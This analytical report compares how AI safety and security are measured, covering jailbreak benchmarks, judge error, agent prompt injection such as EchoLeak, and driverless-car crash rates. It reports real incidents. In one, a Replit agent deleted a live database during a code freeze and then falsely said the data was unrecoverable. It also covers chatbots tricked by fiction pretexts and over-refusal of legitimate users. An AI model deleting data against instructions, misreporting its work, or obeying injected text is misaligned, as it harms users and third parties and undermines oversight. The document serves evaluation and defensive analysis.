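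The non-violating rate (NVR) is the share of answers that the judge accepts. The benchmark's main result is the resilience gap (RG):

$$RG = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

Each model also receives one grade for safety and one for jailbreak resistance. A model is "Excellent" if no more than 0.1% of its answers are violating. The other four grades compare it with a reference model, chosen from capable open models small enough to run easily. A model is "Very Good" if its violating rate is at most half the reference model's, "Good" up to one and a half times, "Fair" up to three times and "Poor" beyond that. The results page for MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* puts the boundaries at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies that about 15.4% of the reference model's answers were violating. A model can therefore be "Good" even if more than a fifth of its answers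 are violating. The grade means that the model is competitive with other current chatbots, but a parent or a school might expect "Good" to mean more.

The baseline describes how a model responds when someone raises a dangerous subject without trying to disguise it. The prompts all concern hazards, whereas most people ask chatbots about recipes, spreadsheets and homework, so a baseline of 80% doesn't mean that one in five everyday answers is harmful.

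### What happened to 39 models

Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models and withheld their names. All had openly published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average non-violating rate fell 19.8 percentage points, from 79.89% on the unaltered prompts to 60.07% under attack. Under attack, 35 models received a lower grade than they had for safety, with 29 dropping one grade and six dropping two. The other four kept their grade, and no model scored better under attack than without it.

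Goel and colleagues benchmark safety and jailbreak resistance separately. They observe that people often consider resistance to attack separately from a model's basic alignment (its training to behave as intended), and that a system can be strong in one without the other. Five of the 39 models were graded "Good" for safety and "Poor" under attack, so a buyer who saw only their safety grades would not have known they were vulnerable. But every model scored lower under attack, which leaves open whether a model can be weak on plain questions and strong under attack.

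### Version 1.0

A year later, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported results for eight named models. It used fewer prompts and dropped the specialised advice hazard category, where a disclaimer is enough to make an answer acceptable. It replaced the judge with a group of models that first checks whether an answer is a refusal. If it isn't, the models score separately whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help.

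| | Version 0.5 (October 2025) | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Original prompts | 1,200 in 12 categories | 264 in 11 categories |
| Violating answers to unaltered prompts | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Violating answers under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Average resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Violating answers that the judge passed in a trial | 17.1% | 16.4% |
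| Acceptable answers that the judge failed in a trial | 29.7% | 37.9% |

Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap does not show that chatbots became more secure, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The three smallest models still had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. The overall average was 7.6 points, so the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero.

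Three of those larger models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, gave fewer violating answers under attack than without it. This result supports keeping the two benchmarks separate, but its cause is unclear. The models may have recognised the attacks and refused, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. The judge may also have failed to understand the answers. The cause matters to a deployer because a model that recognises attacks is more secure, while one that fails to understand them could become easier to attack when its developer makes it more capable.

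Some of the individual gaps are too small to interpret. Each model answered only 264 unaltered prompts, so a baseline near 11% has a sampling error of about four points either way, and the 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B could easily be chance. The average for the small models has a different weakness. It covers only three models, and Maple and colleagues had used one of them, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, to help generate one of the attacks and to choose the most effective attack settings. They disclose this overlap and say it may have exaggerated that model's gap.

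The 11.08% baseline also depends on the choice of prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that had drawn violating answers from at least two of 12 models in a screening round, then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely. This makes sense for a jailbreak test, which needs prompts that models usually handle safely, but it means the baseline does not estimate how often these models mishandle dangerous subjects in general.

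### Whether the judge's mistakes cancel out

The resilience gap is reliable only if the judge's mistakes affect both scores in the same way. In version 0.5, Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges on 921 items they had altered with the attack techniques. They report that the winner had a "false non-violating rate" of 17.1% and a "false violating rate" of 29.7%, but they do not say what these are percentages of.

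The winning judge passed 17.1% of the truly violating answers and failed 29.7% of the truly acceptable ones. This is the only reading of its error rates that fits the results for two rejected candidates, one with a false non-violating rate of 84.8% and another with a false violating rate of 75.9%. If these rates were shares of all the answers, at least 84.8% of the test set would be violating and at least 75.9% acceptable, which is impossible. If they were shares of the answers that each judge passed or failed, the first candidate's figures would make at least 84.8% of the set violating, but the second's would make it at most 24.1%. Maple and colleagues define the rates for version 1.0 as shares of the truly violating and truly acceptable answers.

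Suppose that a share $t$ of a model's answers is truly acceptable. With those error rates, the judge would report

$$\mathrm{NVR} = (1-0.297)\,t + 0.171\,(1-t) = 0.171 + 0.532\,t$$

At these error rates, even a model that never gave a violating answer would score only 70.3%. The 39 models averaged 79.89% on the unaltered prompts, so the judge cannot have made mistakes at these rates in the baseline test. That is plausible, because answers to plain questions are easier to judge. But it means the judge was more accurate, or at least more lenient, in the baseline test than in the attack test, and the comparison subtracts one score from the other.

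The judge's errors could account for the whole measured gap. If the judge erred under attack at the rates found in the trial, the measured 60.07% would correspond to a true rate of about 81%. If it also made no mistakes on the baseline, the true baseline would be 79.89%, and the attacks would have had no overall effect. If the judge instead made errors at the same rates in both halves, the true gap would be larger than the measured one, because random mislabeling makes good and bad models look more alike.

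The trial's error rates probably did not hold under attack either. Three models were "Very Good" for safety, none did better than "Good" under attack, and only one of the three dropped two grades. The other two must have been "Good" under attack, so fewer than 23.1% of their answers were judged violating. At the trial's error rates, even a model that gave no violating answers would have had 29.7% judged violating. The problem is more obvious in version 1.0. A judge that fails 37.9% of acceptable answers should report a violating rate of at least 37.9%, but the measured rate under attack was 18.65%.

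The most likely explanation is that the trials contained more difficult answers than the benchmark did. A plain refusal is easy to label, so the judge has few chances to make mistakes when a model refuses most requests. If this explanation is right, the attacks may account for much of the gap, but neither paper provides the figures needed to say how much. Goel and colleagues argue that their grades compensate for noise because they compare each model with a reference. This works for mistakes that affect all models equally, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's error may vary between models, attacks and hazards, and between the two conditions.

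People could check this by labelling a random sample of answers from each model, half from the baseline and half from the attacks. MLCommons could then correct each score separately. For version 1.0, nine people labelled the first 40 answers in the trial set, and one person labelled the remaining 819. Maple and colleagues plan a larger set of human labels and a new judge for version 1.1.

### An average over known attacks, or the price of a new one

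Even with a perfect judge, the benchmark's score would be an average over the attacks its designers chose. In version 1.0, the most effective family of attacks produced violating answers 35.7% of the time, while the rates for four other families were between 12.0% and 14.9%. The published average across all attacks is 18.65%. Adding more weak attacks would make every model look more secure, even though an attacker would not use them.

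Goel and colleagues say that their grades do not assess risk. They accept that any number of violating answers above zero could represent nearly the same level of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They designed the benchmark to encourage developers to close known weaknesses, and an average score suits that purpose because it improves whenever a developer fixes one. MLCommons could come closer to measuring the worst case by using data it already has to publish the share of prompts for which at least one attack succeeded.

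*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, instead measures security by estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. The researchers call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks. In July 2026, they ran 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by experts against four leading models.

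Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each one found cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the random or expert combinations was a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, estimates that finding one for either model with the same method would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000, if one exists.

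The low prices are better evidence than the high one. FAR.AI found jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, so an attacker with the same tools can expect to find one for a few hundred dollars or less. The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate from a search that found no jailbreaks. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%. The estimate also applies only to attackers who search in the same way. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses, and such methods broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

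Skill also lowers the price of a jailbreak. Against Grok, experts' combinations were universal 385 times out of 500 (77%), compared with 6.3% for random ones. If each attempt cost the same, an expert would pay about a twelfth as much per jailbreak, not counting the expert's time. For Gemini the rates were 46% and 1.8%, which would reduce the price by a factor of about 26. A regulator worried about amateurs could reasonably start from the published prices, but they are higher than a skilled attacker would pay.

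Neither benchmark measures how much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system that does, starting with jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero for capability gain, however often it succeeds. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

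### Who is harmed when a chatbot gives a bad answer

The two halves of the AILuminate test matter to different people. The results by hazard category in version 1.0 show this more clearly than the overall gap does.

| Hazard category | Violating answers, unaltered prompts | Violating answers under attack | Who is mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | The user |
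| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | The people whose details the answer reveals |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | Third parties |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | Third parties |

Attacks made little difference for suicide and self-harm. The models gave violating answers to about one in seven of the plain prompts, so most of the danger to a distressed user was present without an attack. Judged by its resilience gap of two points, this category is one of the least worrying, although it is one of the most serious for the users concerned. The baseline rate, rather than the gap, is the relevant measure for a parent who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager.

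For weapons and violent crime, the plain question nearly always failed and the attack often worked. The user is the attacker and may be satisfied with the answer. The potential victims never used the chatbot and had no say in which one the attacker chose. FAR.AI points out that attackers can also switch to another model when one refuses. The public's protection against this kind of misuse therefore depends heavily on the least secure of the capable models available. A company that switches to a more secure chatbot protects its own reputation but may do little to protect potential victims.

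Some of these percentages represent only a few answers. The 1.56% baseline for violent crimes is three answers out of 192, from eight models that answered 24 prompts each. The sample is large enough to show that attacks made a big difference, but too small to rank the categories with the lowest baselines.

### Conversations that last longer than one question

Each AILuminate test scores a model's answer to a single prompt. People who come to rely on a chatbot may talk to it for months, and a model that answers a first message well may respond differently after hundreds of messages about the same subject.

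The success of an attack can depend heavily on the length of the conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI systems, says that several benchmarks, including AILuminate, understate the risk from persistent attackers because they test one message at a time. Its researchers compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 commercial models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with one prompt and 73% of the time over several. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from low single figures to between 11% and 16%. Attacks on Amazon's three models succeeded less often in longer conversations, and one of these models had the lowest rate in the long-conversation tests, at about 8%. Testers therefore cannot predict how a model will do in a conversation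 by applying a fixed correction to its single-prompt score.

Cisco's conversations simulate people who want to bypass the model's safeguards. A lonely or suicidal user has different aims and writes different messages, so these success rates are weak evidence of how often such a user would come to harm. The study shows that single-prompt tests can miss large changes in behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training lost their effect. This can happen without an attacker, so it is a safety failure, and a single-prompt test would not detect it.

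### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI acknowledged this on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in a California court. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The lawsuit raises the question of whether a vulnerable user who gets around a chatbot's safeguards is a victim of a safety failure or the cause of a security failure.

The parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. ChatGPT repeatedly advised him to seek help. But the parents say that he could get past its refusals by claiming his questions were for a story, and that ChatGPT had suggested this by telling him it could discuss the subject for fiction. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules for conversations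 about self-harm before his death.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. It also argued that he had misused the product, whose terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to bypass its safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was designed to work. By the end of 2025, no court had decided between the two accounts.

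If OpenAI's description is right, Adam's messages amounted to a jailbreak, and he would count as an adversary, just as a teenager who tricks a chatbot out of boredom would. But a safeguard against suicide exists to protect the person typing. Some people in a crisis will give false reasons, rephrase a question or keep asking, so a safeguard that works only for those who accept the first refusal will fail many of the people it is meant for. Tests should therefore treat this persistence as ordinary use, and count the safeguard's failure as a safety failure.

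OpenAI can reasonably respond that novelists write about suicide, and that a chatbot often cannot tell a novelist from a teenager who claims to be one. A developer that had to prevent every such deception might have to refuse the subject altogether. That argument is stronger for a single question than for months of messages, which give the developer far more evidence about who is writing and why. A useful test would simulate long conversations with distressed users who sometimes evade the safeguards, and would measure how often the chatbot notices. Neither half of the AILuminate benchmark does this. A later section covers how courts assign liability for such failures.

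### Legitimate users who are refused

Stricter safeguards also hurt people who ask for harmless things. A nurse may need to know which doses of a drug are dangerous, and a security engineer may need to understand an attack to stop it. If a chatbot refuses to help them, nobody records a safety failure, and they may turn to a less reliable source.

The AILuminate benchmarks do not penalise unnecessary refusals. A clear refusal always counts as non-violating, so a chatbot that refused every request would have a perfect score with and without attacks and a resilience gap of zero. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" and recommend reading the scores alongside measures of capability. Goel and colleagues chose a judge that would pass few violating answers, even though it would fail more acceptable ones, and Maple and colleagues did the same. The judge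 may therefore wrongly mark down a careful, helpful answer to a difficult question, which gives developers a further incentive to favour refusals.

Some of the models that did better under attack may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. Maple and colleagues expect this to rarely affect legitimate users, since few of them write prompts that resemble attacks. They may be right about most users, but people who write fiction or work with unusual text formats could be affected more often. The benchmark can't be used to check this because it has no harmless prompts.

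Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a harmless one. Each model gets two scores, one for the potential harm in its answers and one for how often it refuses the harmless prompts. In the first published results, from June 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 14 out of 100 for risk and refused about 22% of the harmless prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 66 for risk but refused only 1.4% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o1 scored about 22 for risk and refused about 5%.

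Developers have since replaced all three models, so the figures should not guide a purchase today. They also overstate how often ordinary users are refused, because the harmless prompts are on subjects close to those of the dangerous ones. But o1 refused about a quarter as many harmless prompts as Claude did, and its risk score was only about eight points higher, which suggests that the trade-off between risk and refusals is not fixed. A deployer whose customers are nurses or security engineers could write a few hundred questions typical of those customers and count the refusals before choosing a model.

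## Agents that act for a user: their own mistakes and other people's instructions

An AI agent acts for its user as well as answering questions. An office assistant, for example, might read its user's mail and files, send replies, delete documents and buy things. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent's bad decision can take effect before anyone sees it. Agents also read a lot of material that their users did not write, so a stranger with no access to the agent can try to redirect it by emailing its user.

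*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that the model underlying an agent can only produce output such as text, so software around it, the "agent wrapper", carries out the actions. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that deletes messages. If the model replies with specially formatted text that names a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply. The wrapper runs a deletion in the same way whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. In one of Rescorla's examples, an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who works on AI safety, although nobody had attacked the agent.

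### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from plain-language instructions. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was to be changed, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent then falsely said that the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually.

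Nobody had attacked the agent, so this was a safety failure. It issued the destructive commands after some of its database queries returned no results. The commands reached live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and live use, which SaaStr had not realised.

Lemkin, the user who had put the agent to work on his company's data, bore most of the harm. It is less clear who else was harmed. The AI Incident Database records the deletion as *Incident 1152* and lists the end users of the SaaStr database among those harmed. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists only business as an affected group. It classifies the harm as economic and reputational and gives no severity score. Its AI-generated text also describes the data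 loss as permanent, which SaaStr's account contradicts.

The agent's false statement was harder to detect than the missing database, which Lemkin was well placed to notice. A less persistent user might have believed the statement and given up on data that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports. The company then separated the test and live databases. According to Replit, its agent can no longer modify a live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the test database can still reach live data when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. It also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, though SaaStr doubts that this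 enforces a code freeze.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending the employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The email contained instructions to Copilot worded like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email and follow the instructions. It could then put confidential information into its answer in a form that sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

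The attack could have harmed the organisation, its staff and anyone whose details appeared in the files Copilot could retrieve. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, it could have leaked anything Copilot was working with, including the whole chat history, and Copilot's default settings had very likely put organisations using it at risk. Aim Labs is the research team of Aim, a startup that sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but Microsoft also rated the flaw as critical.

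Microsoft said that no customers were affected. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot would have hidden the source of the instructions, so an employee could not easily have checked Microsoft's claim. Stealing data, unlike deleting a database, leaves the original in place, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing was taken. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also listed no known exploitation, but it recorded that assessment only three days after the flaw became public.

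Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and then completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Goldman reports that the repair took five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very slow. He attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the flaw. Aim calls EchoLeak the first no-click attack on an AI agent, but Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which the victim had to click a link. The underlying weakness was not new, and Microsoft had already had warning of it.

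EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the record, in which Microsoft rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5 ("high"). Both judged the attack easy to carry out and capable of exposing highly confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also assumed that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data.

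These scores measure how much damage a flaw could allow, not how much it has caused, so a flaw with no known victims has a score of 9.3. The OECD's entry for a deletion that did happen has no severity score. A company that compared agents by their vulnerability scores would not learn about failures like the one at SaaStr.

### How testers measure both

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for testing agents with and without prompt injection that later researchers have built on. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each simulation also has several attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each attacked case pairs one user task with one attacker's goal, so the bank's 16 tasks and nine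 goals make 144 cases. The four simulations together have 629.

The benchmark reports three figures:

- **Task success without attack** is the share of the user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- **Task success under attack** is the share of the attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effects that the attacker wanted.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of the attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

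The last two need not add up to 100%. If an agent completes the user's task properly in 70 of 100 attacked cases and does what the attacker wants in 20, it does neither in the other 10. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working would count those 10 as successes too.

AgentDojo checks the outcome of each task with ordinary code that inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. Using code avoids most of the judge problems that affect the chatbot benchmarks, but someone has to write a check for every task.

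In 2024, the tested models completed less than 66% of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had redirected them. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence, so it is best read alongside task success.

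An agent's success rate on tasks when it is not under attack is a poor measure of how dangerous its own mistakes are. An agent that cannot find an appointment and one that deletes the whole calendar both fail the task and get the same score. OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark for agents that operate a computer, comes closer to measuring the danger because it separates three sources of harm: deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and the model's own misbehaviour. For each, the relevant measure is the share of tasks in which the agent does something harmful. The Replit deletion is an example of the model's own misbehaviour, and EchoLeak is an example of prompt injection. Deliberate misuse can be either a safety or a security failure, depending on whether the user has to defeat a safeguard.

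Destructive mistakes are also hard to measure because they should be rare. By the rule of three, an agent that makes no destructive mistakes in 97 tasks could still make them in about 3% of similar tasks. At 100 tasks a day, that would be about three a day.

### Results for recent models

*AutoDojo* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a leading model, on AgentDojo's tasks. Without an attack, the model completed 89.5% of them, well above the best result from 2024. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. With PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injected instructions, none of those attacks succeeded, but the model completed only 54.4% of its tasks without an attack. With the filter still on, attacks generated by AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% on the banking tasks, which was more often than the fixed attacks did without the filter.

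A perfect score against fixed attacks gave little assurance about new ones, as with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Here, the defence also kept the agent from doing a great deal of ordinary work.

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. In the results for Opus 5 that Schneier discussed, the success rate within 15 attempts was ten times the rate for one. Those results can't be compared with DeepSeek's, which come from different tasks and attacks.

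Testers also differ in what they count as an attempt. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses a measure called Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of $N$ separate attempts succeeds. Each attempt is a complete run in which software optimises an attack and then tests it. A run may take far more work than an amateur's single email, so Success@5 could describe a much stronger attacker than "within five attempts" suggests.

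Incidents like the one at SaaStr prove that agents make destructive mistakes, but calculating a comparable rate would also require the number of similar tasks that agents completed without trouble. A buyer should ask a supplier for both numbers, and for a description of what the agent was allowed to delete, send or buy during the test.

### Choosing between two agents

Suppose a supplier offers two agents with the following invented results. Agent A makes fewer mistakes, and agent B resists prompt injection better.

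| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success without attack | 95% | 90% |
| Destructive mistakes without attack | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 4 in 10,000 tasks |
| Task success under attack | 75% | 85% |
| Attack success rate, one attempt | 5% | 0.5% |

The better choice depends on how often the agent will read an attacker's instructions and what a hijacked agent could do. The expected cost of harmful actions per task is roughly

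$$m\,C_m + q\,a\,C_a$$

where $m$ is the rate of destructive mistakes, $q$ is the share of tasks in which the agent reads an attack, and $a$ is the attack success rate. $C_m$ and $C_a$ are the costs of a mistake and of a successful attack. If the two cost the same, B does less harm once more than one task in 150 contains an attack. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as a mistake, the threshold falls to one in 1,500.

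A private user who sets 20 tasks a day can expect a destructive mistake less than once a year from A and about three times a year from B. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, A will be hijacked about once every three years and B about once every 27. B is the better choice only if a hijacking is at least seven times as bad as a mistake, which is probably the case if the agent can spend money from the user's bank account but probably not if it can only rearrange a calendar.

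A shop might have its agent read 2,000 customer emails a day, of which 20 contain an attack. About one attack a day would succeed against A, and about one every ten days against B. With the agents' own mistakes included, A would take about 1.2 harmful actions a day and B about 0.9. If the worst the agent can do is issue a wrong refund, and other software limits refunds to $50, choosing B would save about $15 a day in wrong refunds. But B would also leave about 100 more emails a day for staff to answer, which would cost much more, so the shop should choose A. If a hijacked agent could also send out the customer list, the shop should choose B or, better still, remove that ability.

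The hospital's decision affects people who have no say in it. Suppose its agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, reads referral letters and patients' emails, and can open every patient's records. A mistake might erase the record of one patient's allergy, while a hijacking might expose everyone's records. If the hospital considers the hijacking 1,000 times as bad, B is the better choice even if only two or three attacks arrive in a year. But B would also make a destructive mistake every two or three days, which no hospital should accept. To keep each agent from doing the worst thing it is prone to, the hospital could use B for correspondence, without permission to change records, and A for updating records, without access to outside mail or any way to send data out.

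All these calculations treat $q$ as fixed, but attackers try more often when attacks succeed. If attackers learned that the shop's agent paid out for one doctored email in 20, far more than 20 a day would arrive, some of them repeated attempts by the same attacker. A buyer who is unsure about $q$ should repeat the calculation with a much higher value.

### Protections that help with both

Narrow permissions limit the damage from both an agent's mistakes and an attacker's instructions. Once Replit's agent could no longer modify a live database, neither a mistake nor an attacker who hijacked it could cause it to delete one. Reddy and Gujral draw a similar lesson from EchoLeak and recommend least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs. In that case, Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and it combined emails from strangers with internal files in the same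 answer.

Organisations don't have to remove every permission, because the danger often comes from a combination. Willison warns against giving one system access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of data theft. Organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails, for instance, though it then can't summarise a message from a customer. Restricting what an agent can send out also prevents some accidental disclosures, such as attaching the wrong file to an email.

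Making actions reversible can help when an agent makes a harmful change, but not when it leaks information. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots that let a user restore a project, including connected databases, to an earlier state. This works whether a mistake or an attack caused the damage. A leak can't be undone, so snapshots would not have helped against EchoLeak, and they don't help when an agent discloses information by mistake.

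Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them too. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a routine task, and the resulting 30-hour outage also disrupted the platform's customers. The OECD summary is AI-generated, like the one that wrongly called SaaStr's loss permanent, so its details may be wrong. If the deletion took nine seconds, no human supervisor could have stepped in, and only a limit on what the agent could delete would have saved the data.

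Requiring a person to approve risky actions can also catch both kinds of failure, provided the system identifies which actions are risky. A deletion is obviously risky, but in the EchoLeak attack Copilot only answered a question, so an approval step for sending, deleting or buying would not have applied.

Clear instructions also seem to help with both problems. AutoDojo sorted the bank tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, 23.2% in an intermediate group and 13.9% when the user specified everything. Each group contains only a few tasks, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the other simulations generally showed the same pattern. A request such as "do what this email asks" lets an attacker supply the action. Rescorla also lists poorly phrased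 instructions as one reason agents misbehave without an attacker. Clear instructions can still fail, as Lemkin's eleven warnings showed.

### Protections that help mainly with one

Input filters are meant to stop attackers, and they don't help when an agent misreads an honest request. They can also worsen ordinary performance if they block harmless text that resembles an instruction, which is probably what happened with PIGuard. If a deployer's agent rarely reads outside content, such a filter would take a lot of work and prevent very little harm.

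Better instruction following mainly reduces the agent's own mistakes. The SaaStr incident would not have happened if the model had reliably obeyed the code freeze. But better instruction following can also make a model more useful to an attacker if the model cannot tell whose instructions it is following, since it receives all text as a single stream. Gruss compares such an agent to a person who does everything he reads. Researchers are training models to distinguish a user's instructions from the material they process, which would help with prompt injection but would not stop a model from misunderstanding its own user. Giving an agent better information, as Replit did by letting its agent consult the company's documentation on backups, also addresses mistakes rather than attacks.

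### Whether to trust any agent that reads outside material

Rescorla argues that an agent becomes untrustworthy as soon as it reads input from a third party, because nobody knows how to rule out prompt injection. He recommends that designers assume the model is as malicious as possible and limit what it can do. He gives the same advice even where there is no attacker, because models are unpredictable and people give ambiguous instructions.

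The argument is persuasive as a rule for setting permissions. Designers can list the files an agent can open and the accounts it can spend from, even though they cannot predict every mistake a model might make or every email an attacker might write. Restricting that access limits the damage whatever the cause, provided the software that enforces the restrictions works. It also protects people who never appear in a test, such as the executives in SaaStr's database, by keeping their records out of the agent's reach.

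Assuming the worst of every model is an inadequate rule for choosing between agents. It gives a designer no reason to prefer an agent compromised by 2% of attacks to one compromised by 20%, yet the difference matters to everyone who uses them. Most useful work also requires some dangerous permission. Rescorla acknowledges that agents become more dangerous as they become more useful, and that a deployer has to balance the two. The shop in the example cannot let its agent issue refunds without accepting some wrong ones, and it can predict how many only from a measured failure rate.

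Permissions also cannot protect people from a wrong answer. Rescorla notes that limiting an agent's actions does not stop an attacker who hides a line in a research paper telling an AI reviewer to praise the paper. The reviewer is allowed to write reviews, including bad ones. An agent can also make mistakes while staying within its permissions. If it leaves out an allergy when summarising a patient's referral letter, the doctor who relies on the summary may still prescribe the wrong drug. A hospital therefore needs to restrict what the agent can do and test how often its summaries are wrong, both with ordinary letters and with letters that someone has tampered with.

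## Driverless cars: crashes per mile and attacks on a fleet

Unlike AI agents, driverless cars have a record of how much they were used without trouble. An operator knows how many miles its cars have driven, and since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required it to report crashes. Anyone with both numbers can calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. This makes driverless cars the clearest case for measuring safety, but the mileage provides almost no information about what an attacker could do to the cars.

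### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates about 4,000 driverless taxis in the United States, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

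| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
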